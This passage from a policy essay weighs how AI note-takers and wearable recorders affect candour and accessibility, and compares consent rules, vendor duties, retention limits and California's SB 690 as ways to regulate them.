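The case for caution is weaker in ordinary meetings. Stoller says workers should treat recorded meetings more like written documents than private conversations. Suppose an engineer has a vague doubt about a brake part. In an unrecorded meeting she might say, "I don't like this, but I can't tell you why." If she has learned to treat every meeting as a document, she may wait until she can prove it, and by then the part may be in production. Her silence might help the company in court but would endanger drivers.

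Lawyers gave employees similar warnings about email, and companies kept using it, but employees could still talk in person. If software transcribes those conversations too, employees have fewer places to raise a doubt informally.

The middle course is to decide beforehand which meetings need a transcript. Stoller reports that some organizations keep summaries instead of full transcripts, or give hosts a "kill switch" to use when a discussion becomes sensitive. A kill switch limits both what is stored and what can be used later. A summary helps less than it seems to, because the other side in a lawsuit can demand it too, and without the transcript nobody can show that it got a remark wrong.

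### Who holds back most

A transcript is riskier for people who already face harsher consequences for mistakes. A senior manager can explain away a careless remark and can often decide who sees the record, while a junior employee in a meeting with Otter's bot can't turn it off. Read AI says that junior staff censor themselves in traditional meetings and that visible data on talking time helps. The data may help where managers use it to invite people to speak, but they could also use it to mark someone down for being quiet.

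Sources disagree about whether recording helps or discourages people working in a second language. ASAE's *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (2026) warns that they may fear making a grammatical mistake "permanent", and may rely on prepared statements or speak less. UC Today's *AI in Meetings* argues that captions, transcripts and translation reduce the advantage of fast talkers and native speakers. Both could be right, because captions help someone follow a discussion while the stored transcript makes them nervous about speaking. ASAE suggests making recording optional in sensitive sessions and letting people contribute by chat or afterwards.

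Recording probably puts more pressure on workers to keep quiet when they are discussing pay or a union than in a routine meeting, because they could lose their jobs if the wrong person reads the transcript. None of the studies above tested this. US labor law protects most private-sector employees who have these discussions with one another, and an employer may not spy on them or give workers the impression that it is doing so. But an employer's note-taker that stays on after the manager leaves could record them, and employees have reason to worry that a manager might read the transcript, even if none does.

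Age may matter too. At the English fracture clinic studied by Kathiramalai and colleagues, 8 of 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred that the clinic not use an AI scribe, compared with none of the 15 aged 45 to 59 and 4 of the 18 under 45. This preference did not rise steadily with age, and the groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

### What speakers gain from a record

Recording can also make it easier to take part. A deaf employee may depend on captions to follow a meeting. Captions don't have to be saved, but someone who is watching them or an interpreter can't easily take notes at the same time, and may need the transcript afterwards.

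Recordings can also help people remember what was said. *The Feasibility and Acceptability of Sharing Video Recordings* reports on a trial that gave people with the neurological disease ALS, and their caregivers, videos of their clinic visits. One caregiver found advice in the video that she had neither written down nor remembered. The 14 clinicians reported no harm to the visits, and some felt more accountable while recording and saw this as good.

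A record can also protect someone from another person's version of events. Hinds argues in Katie Couric Media that a transcript makes it easier to see who first proposed an idea that a male colleague later repeated, and that people speak up more when they know their words will be kept. She offers no measurement for the second claim, which is roughly the opposite of Harlan's. But Harlan himself had relied on the value of an accurate record in *Lopez*, where a tape supported an agent's testimony about a bribe. The Fireflies transcript similarly supported Ms. Waninger's discrimination suit.

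These benefits depend on the record being accurate. In *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, 28% of patients' comments about benefits mentioned accurate notes, and one patient said they often found errors in the notes their doctors wrote. But accuracy was also the most common worry, raised in 39% of the comments about concerns, while 13% mentioned dislike of being recorded. If a company deletes the original audio to reassure nervous speakers, an employee accused of something she didn't say loses her best evidence that the transcript is wrong.

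## Whether consent can work when recording is constant, and what could replace it

Recording a conversation helps some people and makes others speak less freely, so there is a case for letting each speaker decide whether to be recorded. All-party consent laws do that, but they assume that asking everyone is practical and that the answers are meaningful. Both assumptions weaken as recording becomes constant.

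### The arithmetic of asking

Suppose the host of an eight-person meeting asks the other seven for permission to use an AI note-taker. If each person independently agrees with probability 0.9, the chance that all seven agree is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. A tool that 90% of people accept would therefore be unavailable in just over half of such meetings. For all seven to agree in nine meetings out of ten, each person would need to agree about 98.5% of the time.

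The result depends heavily on how people answer. The table applies the same calculation to the response rates of patients whose doctors used, or might use, an AI scribe. The last column is only an illustration, because these patients answered alone rather than among colleagues in a meeting.

| Group | Share who agreed | Chance that seven such people all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente patients, after a sign or spoken explanation | Over 99.5% | Over 96% |
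| NYU Langone patients, after a brief description | 81.6% | 24% |
| NYU Langone patients, after a fuller description | 55.3% | 1.6% |

In practice, people also influence one another's answers. Someone who has heard six colleagues say yes will probably say yes too. If all seven always gave the same answer, the original figure would rise from 48% to 90%, though some of that rise would come from social pressure.

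Asking for consent is time-consuming for a person who wears a recorder all day. If they have 20 conversations a day and asking takes 30 seconds, they spend ten minutes a day asking, or about 61 hours a year. Thirty seconds is a reasonable estimate, based on a script that Liou suggests in *How to Ask for Consent and Let Others Know You Are Recording* for people who wear the Limitless pendant, a clip-on microphone that transcribes conversations. The script is just over 40 words long and takes 15 to 20 seconds to say, and the other person then has to think and answer. It doesn't mention the company's storage of the recording or AI training.

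### When many people wear recorders

The number of wearable recorders is growing quickly. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui et al., 2026) cites market research showing that shipments of smart glasses without displays rose 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled in 2025.

If one person in ten wore a recorder, someone without one who had 20 one-to-one conversations a day would get about two consent requests daily. If half the population wore recorders, that person would get about ten. In a group of eight, the chance that at least one person has a recorder is 57% at the lower rate of use and over 99% at the higher rate.

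If eight people each wear a recording device, each needs permission from the other seven, which makes 56 permissions. A single question to the group could replace them, but only if all eight products handled speech the same way. Their storage periods and training policies may differ, and anyone who objected would have to watch several people turn off their devices.

Mutual recording is easier between people who know each other well. Marketplace (2025) describes a couple, Ikeda and Comans, who both turn on recording pendants after work. Ikeda values having a record even of their fights, including the "deeply unflattering things" people say in them. A couple can agree once to record each other, and either partner can later change their mind, but their agreement doesn't cover a visiting friend.

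### What privacy scholars say is wrong with consent

The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) that consent works best when requests are rare, the possible harm is easy to picture, and people have reason to take the choice seriously. It fails when people don't understand what they are agreeing to, can't realistically refuse, or lack the capacity to decide. A patient's consent to an operation usually meets the conditions for good consent, but a person's consent to the tenth recording request of the day does not.

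Their conditions separate two uses of a recording that a single "yes" often covers. Most people can imagine a colleague quoting them from a transcript, so they can decide fairly sensibly whether to allow it. They have much more trouble picturing what happens when a company they have never dealt with stores their speech and trains a model on it. Consent may therefore be adequate for the colleague's record but defective for the vendor's use. The court in *Busby* similarly distinguished recording a call from Invoca's own use of it.

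Daniel Solove, also a law professor, proposes in *Murky Consent* (2024) that the law stop treating privacy consent as either valid or invalid. Most consent falls somewhere in between, and he would let it authorize only limited uses. A company relying on it would still have duties, such as not defeating people's reasonable expectations and not exposing them to unreasonable risk. Staying on a call after a notice, for example, might permit a transcript for the people in the meeting but not indefinite storage. The drawback is that neither the host nor the vendor could be sure in advance what the consent allowed, and a wrong guess could bring damages of $5,000 per violation.

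Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* starts with the setting rather than the individual's choice. According to the summary in *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a flow of information violates privacy when it breaches the norms of the context it came from. Those norms depend on the setting, people's roles in it and the terms on which information may pass between them. A patient's description of a symptom belongs in the doctor's notes, but sending it to a software company's product team breaks the norms of a medical visit, even if the patient ticked a consent box.

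The theory is harder to apply where norms are still forming, as Wang and colleagues say they are for constant recording. Norms can also change to match what people already do. If companies transcribe every meeting for five years, employees may come to expect it without being any better off. Nissenbaum addresses this by asking whether a new practice serves the purpose of the setting. Medicine needs patients to speak frankly, so a practice that makes them guarded fails that test even if it becomes common.

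### Is one spoken sentence too much to ask?

Defenders of all-party consent can reply that "I'd like to transcribe this, does anyone mind?" takes five seconds and asks everyone in a meeting at once. Only someone who wants to record every conversation would spend ten minutes a day asking, and the law has no obvious duty to make that convenient. The rule may also be working as intended when only 48% of meetings can be recorded, because in the other 52% at least one person didn't want a recording, and an all-party rule exists to respect that objection. But one person's refusal also denies a transcript to the other seven, one of whom may be deaf and rely on it.

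On this view, people don't ask for consent because they seldom face consequences. Lawsuits over website tracking show how much detection matters. Supporters of a bill to limit these suits say the number under CIPA rose from about 600 in early 2025 to 4,000 eighteen months later. Anyone can find a tracker by visiting a website, but Granola's app leaves nothing for the other participants in a conversation to find.

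More enforcement would get more people to ask for consent, but some would ask reluctantly. Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China. The bystanders wanted more say over data sharing, and more prior consent, than the wearers were willing to give. In sensitive settings, 65% to 90% of bystanders said they would act to protect themselves. The survey suggests that some wearers don't ask because they don't want to be refused, although it used imagined scenarios and concerned cameras.

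A penalty also can't make people explain what they don't know. A host who remembers to ask for consent may still not know whether the vendor trains its AI on meetings.

### Phones that announce the recording

Several designs spare the user from having to ask for consent. The simplest is an automatic announcement. Since 2024, the iPhone's built-in call recorder has played a spoken notice to both people when recording starts, so the caller doesn't have to remember to mention it and the other person can learn of it without looking at a screen.

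The evidence for this design is mostly legal. An adequate announcement gives the person recording the defenses recognized in *Kearney*, though a bare announcement gives a separate AI vendor much less protection. The announcement is also easy to avoid, because someone who wants to record secretly can put the call on speaker and run a different app on another device.

### The Limitless pendant's consent mode

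Limitless advertised a "consent mode" that would keep its pendant from recording an unfamiliar voice until that person agreed aloud. News reports said the mode was off by default. Irina Raicu, who directs internet ethics at Santa Clara University, called this "a troubling signal about respect for privacy" in the university's *This Always-Recording AI Microphone Will Make Your Coworkers Hate You*.

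A deeper problem is that the mode, though meant to protect bystanders, might itself break the law. The pendant must already be listening to hear someone agree, and it must compare a voice with others to tell whether it is unfamiliar. That comparison could require a voiceprint of a person who has agreed to nothing. Illinois's biometric privacy law requires written consent before a voiceprint is collected, so a spoken "yes" afterward would not be enough.

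Ikeda and Comans's pendants often confused their voices. A consent mode that made the same mistake would record someone who had refused because they sounded like someone who hadn't.

The company's written rules make the wearer responsible for getting consent. Liou tells wearers to ask before turning the pendant on, stop if anyone refuses, and delete recordings of people who never agreed. She also warns them not to rely on the pendant's light. The rules are sensible, but one forbids leaving the pendant on at all times, which is hard to reconcile with selling a device that records the whole day.

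A wearer who follows the rules still tells people little about the company that makes the pendant. Liou writes in *Talking to Someone Wearing the Pendant* that Limitless may use these people's speech to train AI models, including other companies' models. According to Limitless, how long the audio is kept depends mainly on the wearer, who can choose a day, a week, a month, a year or forever. Someone who agrees to be recorded by the pendant over coffee would have to look up whether their speech may be used for training and ask the wearer how long the audio will be kept.

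Privacy policies can also change after people agree to them. After Meta bought Limitless, Siroker told existing customers in *Limitless has been acquired by Meta* that they would have to accept a new privacy policy. This requirement applied only to customers, not to the people they had recorded.

### Microphones that ignore everyone else

Another design is meant to make other people's consent unnecessary. In one prototype necklace, a motion sensor against the wearer's throat detects the vibrations of their speech, and the microphone is on only while they are talking.

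In a laboratory test with 12 people, the necklace's errors lasted 9% as long as the wearers' speech. Most were false alarms, in which the microphone opened while the wearer was silent. The designers then showed 150 people a video of a similar pendant. They told one group that it recorded only the wearer and the other that it recorded continuously. On a six-point scale, the first group agreed somewhat more that the device wouldn't offend people (3.43 against 2.82). But both groups thought it raised privacy issues, with averages of 4.76 and 5.08.

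The remaining concern is justified, because the open microphone also captures anyone who talks over the wearer. One side of a conversation can also reveal the other, as when a wearer says, "So the scan is on Tuesday, and they think it has spread?" The design suits people who want to dictate or improve their own speech, but it is almost useless for remembering what a doctor said.

### Consent that travels with the transcript

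A transcript may move from a note-taking app to a sales database and then to an analytics company, with no record of what the speakers agreed to. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, is developing vCon, a common file format for conversations. One file can hold the list of participants, the recording, and any transcript or summary made from it. A proposed addition would record who consented, for which purposes and until when, with a pointer to proof such as the moment in the audio when they said yes. Software that received the file could then check whether a speaker had ruled out AI training.

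A digital signature can show that nobody has altered a record since someone signed it, but not that the record was true in the first place. Jose Saucedo alleges that Abridge automatically wrote into patients' charts that they had consented to recording, and a signature on such an entry would not prove that the patient had consented.

The format also depends on companies to obey it, but it might still help a speaker whose refusal a company ignored. *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026) describes suits against websites that offered visitors a choice about cookies and then allegedly tracked them anyway. Most of these suits have survived motions to dismiss. A stored refusal would give a meeting participant similar evidence, if they could get the file.

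### What California's Senate Bill 690 changed

California recently considered giving up consent for most commercial recording. The version of Senate Bill 690 that passed the state senate 35–0 would have exempted any "commercial business purpose" from CIPA's wiretapping, eavesdropping and recording rules. Its author, Anna Caballero, wanted to stop lawsuits over ordinary websites, but the exemption was much broader. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on July 1, 2026, warned that it would also cover recordings of confidential conversations.

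The bill took its definition of "business purpose" from the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), the state's general data-protection law for companies. That definition includes improving a company's own service, if the use of personal information is necessary and proportionate. Otter and ConverseNow could have argued that training on conversations qualified. If courts had agreed, most of the California claims against AI transcription companies would have failed.

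Supporters wanted these practices to fall under the CCPA instead, which mostly lets people opt out of the sale or sharing of their data and doesn't require companies to ask first. They quoted Alastair Mactaggart, who sponsored the act, as saying that most people would just click "I agree" to any request. Ashkan Soltani, another of its architects, called the problem "opt-in fatigue". Richards and Hartzog make a similar argument, but they want stronger duties on companies, while the supporters use it to justify asking for consent less often.

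Opponents answered that people can't opt out of collection by a company they don't know about, and the committee found that objection persuasive. It is especially strong for AI note-takers, since Justin Brewer, for example, could not have opted out of Otter's training before he learned that Otter had his words. The CCPA also applies only to businesses above certain thresholds, so it would not cover an individual host, and it leaves enforcement to the attorney general and a state agency.

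At the July hearing, Caballero agreed to replace the exemption with a much narrower change. The legislature passed the new version on August 28, according to Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690*, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 30. Starting January 1, 2027, only the attorney general will be able to bring a pen-register claim against a private business over a website or app. This limit also applies to pending claims in cases filed in the two years before that date. WilmerHale notes that the underlying conduct remains illegal and that suits over recording without everyone's consent can continue.

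The law therefore does not help Otter or Granola, and it may lead to more lawsuits under the section they are accused of violating. Pan and colleagues expect plaintiffs to recast their pen-register claims as wiretapping claims under section 631, which are harder to prove. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2026) object that an "under-resourced attorney general" will now be the only enforcer of the website rules.

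The legislature could still rewrite more of CIPA. Newsom said in his signing message that other old parts of the act were also open to abuse, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a reference to the wiretapping section. Caballero's office expects the legislature to return to the subject. In 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the act's language "a total mess" and suggested starting again. In a new section 631, the legislature could specify whether a vendor that is able to use a conversation for its own purposes counts as an outsider.

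The fight over SB 690 also bears on how any new rule should be enforced. The bill's sponsor, the Alliance for Legal Fairness, cited 64 health-care class actions under CIPA in which lawyers' fees averaged over $2 million per case and class members received an average of $17.67. These figures come from one side of the debate, but if they are roughly right, private suits compensate people poorly. The suits may still deter companies that a busy attorney general is unlikely to pursue.

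### Duties on vendors instead of users

A law could make the vendor responsible for telling people about transcription. Any product that captures other people's speech would have to notify them before it starts and let them stop it. A company can design that notice once for millions of conversations, and it knows how it stores recordings and uses them for training, which most users don't know. A regulator can buy the product and test it, as it could have tested the indicators that SB 1130 would have required on wearables.

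The rule would not cover someone who transcribes a meeting with free software on their own laptop, with no vendor involved. That gap is tolerable because nobody outside the meeting receives the speech. A law that dictated the notice's wording could also face a First Amendment challenge.

The law could also require vendors to delete a person's speech on request. The CCPA already gives consumers a right to deletion, but only for information that a business collected *from* them. A vendor might argue that Brewer's words came from its account holder. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a similar loophole for data brokers and had passed SB 923, which would require a covered business to delete a person's information whatever its source. Such a right would help someone in Brewer's position more than another line in a privacy policy, though he would still have to find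 out which company to ask.

### No training without every speaker's agreement

A narrower rule would let hosts transcribe conversations but forbid vendors to train on a conversation unless everyone in it had agreed. As before, if each of seven people agrees with probability 0.9, more than half of the meetings will lack unanimous consent. Under this rule, those meetings would stay out of the training data, but their hosts would still get transcripts. Participants could therefore refuse to let a vendor train on their speech without blocking a colleague's notes.

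The rule would also make some current legal disputes less important. If not everyone in a conversation had agreed, a vendor that obeyed the rule would use the conversation only to serve its customer, which is what the extension test requires. For training, the vendor could instead pay volunteers to record speech.

Enforcement would be difficult because nobody outside a company can see what went into a model. The state would need audits or employees willing to report violations, and if a violation were discovered after training, it might be too late to remove the speech from the model. The software may also get worse at understanding people with a stammer or slurred speech if few of them volunteer, and some of those people rely on it most.

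### Keeping less of what people say

Short retention periods address the worry that a careless remark will be kept for years. A rule might let a vendor keep the transcript for a month and the audio for three days, the period GDD suggests in Germany.

Deletion is difficult because AI memory tools keep more than a transcript. *REMORA*, the account of an assistant for people with memory loss, describes an early version that spread each memory across three databases, so the software could still retrieve a memory if deletion failed in one of them. The developers moved everything into a single database for that reason. A retention law would have to cover summaries, search indexes and other derived data, or a company could delete a transcript and keep most of its contents.

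A vendor could try to protect people by keeping a short summary of each conversation and discarding the words. *Evaluating Memory Capability in Continuous Lifelog Scenario* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems with questions about simulated conversations, some of them spread over a year. A simple system that searched the original text answered better than specialized systems that condensed it. Real conversations are messier, but the result suggests that discarding the words early makes these assistants less accurate. The loss would be greatest for someone with dementia who wants to know what their daughter said last month.

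On-device processing avoids part of this conflict. If a phone transcribes and stores the conversation without sending it anywhere, no vendor can train on it, and the user can keep the record as long as they need it. But this doesn't help a worker who fears the manager if the transcript is on the manager's phone. Older or cheaper devices may also be unable to run good speech recognition, and some people can't afford to replace them.

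### Places where nobody may record

Some settings could exclude recorders. Wang and colleagues asked 20 people, in pairs of one researcher and one experienced user, to assess 12 ways of protecting bystanders from camera glasses. Noticeable signals also interrupted people. Tools for refusing to be recorded gave bystanders power but made them responsible for protecting themselves, and automatic blocking took choices away from the wearer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rules should vary by place, with a light-touch signal in public, some negotiation in semi-public settings, and automatic protection in sensitive ones.

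Banning recording in settings such as support groups and changing rooms puts contextual integrity into practice, and people there would not have to ask one another for consent. A ban is easy to explain, and staff can enforce it against devices they recognize.

Deciding where to allow recording is harder. Liou tells pendant wearers not to record in a doctor's office, where other people may be sharing sensitive information. But *REMORA* opens with a doctor who mentions how often to take a drug while already leaving the room. For a patient with a failing memory, few sentences matter more. A rule could forbid recording in the waiting room but allow it in the consultation if the doctor knows. This would protect other people in the waiting room with little loss to the patient.

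### Limits on using transcripts as evidence

Limits on how transcripts can be used would help people who hold back because their words might be used against them. Federal law and section 632 already keep many illegal recordings out of court, although the California Supreme Court ruled in *People v. Guzman* (2019) that section 632's exclusion no longer applies in criminal cases. A new rule could also cover lawful transcripts, for example by stopping an employer from disciplining someone for a remark that an AI note-taker recorded in a routine meeting.

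A blanket ban would hurt employees like Ms. Waninger, who would have lost the transcript from Fireflies that supported her discrimination claim. The rule could instead let employees use transcripts to prove mistreatment while barring employers from searching them for grounds to punish. But no rule of evidence would stop a manager who has read a damaging remark from passing someone over for promotion without mentioning it.

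### The case for a uniform one-party rule

Most states already let any participant record a conversation, and Congress could end the conflict between state laws by extending that rule to the whole country. The host of a video meeting would no longer need to know where each participant was, and an employee could legally record a manager's threats in person as well as on the phone. Someone who records conversations because of a poor memory would not have to disclose a disability to every new acquaintance.

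The rule is weak because the one person who must consent is usually the person who wants the recording. It would still let participants record secretly, which worried Jesse Unruh and is a more pressing problem now that AI transcription is cheap. A national rule would also let Brewer's colleague consent to Otter's use of Brewer's speech, unless the law dealt with vendors separately.

A compromise would let participants record for their own use but require everyone's agreement before a company could use the conversation for its own purposes. This follows the distinction between the participant who taped a call in *Rogers* and the friend who listened on an extension in *Ribas*. It would protect people from vendors, but participants could still record one another without consent.

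### Comparing the options

| Option | What it mainly protects | Who bears the burden | How easily it can be enforced | What disabled users could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-party consent | Each speaker's choice | The person recording | Poorly, if the recording is secret | Captions or a memory aid, if one person refuses |
| Notice and a stop button from the vendor | The chance to object | Vendors | Well, by testing products | The same, if anyone can stop the tool |
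| No training without every speaker's agreement | Speech from a vendor's own use | Vendors | Only through audits or insiders | Some accuracy for unusual speech |
| Short retention | People's past remarks | Vendors and users | Fairly well, with audits | Long-term memory aids |
| On-device processing | Speech from outsiders | Device makers and buyers | Fairly well, by inspecting network traffic | Access, if they can't afford a newer device |
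| Recording-free settings | Strangers and sensitive groups | Wearers and staff | Well for visible devices | Help in the places covered |
| Limits on evidence | Speakers facing punishment | Employers and litigants | Well in court, poorly outside it | Proof of discrimination |
| Uniform one-party rule | The person recording | Everyone else | Hardly needs enforcement | Very little |

Regulators can most easily check rules that apply to products and places. Rules that depend on what individuals do in private are hard to enforce, which is a reason to rely less on individual consent without abandoning it. A short spoken notice is still worthwhile because it takes seconds and lets people leave or change the subject. Consent is a poor way to control storage and AI training, and fixed limits on vendors would work better.

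Disabled users need exceptions, but the exceptions can be narrower than a general right to record. A deaf person can follow a meeting with live captions that nobody stores, so the captions can stay on even if a colleague objects to a transcript. A person with memory loss needs a stored record. The law could let them keep one on their own device for personal use while barring the vendor from training on it. They should not have to prove a diagnosis to each person they meet, but without a proof requirement, others could easily abuse the exception.
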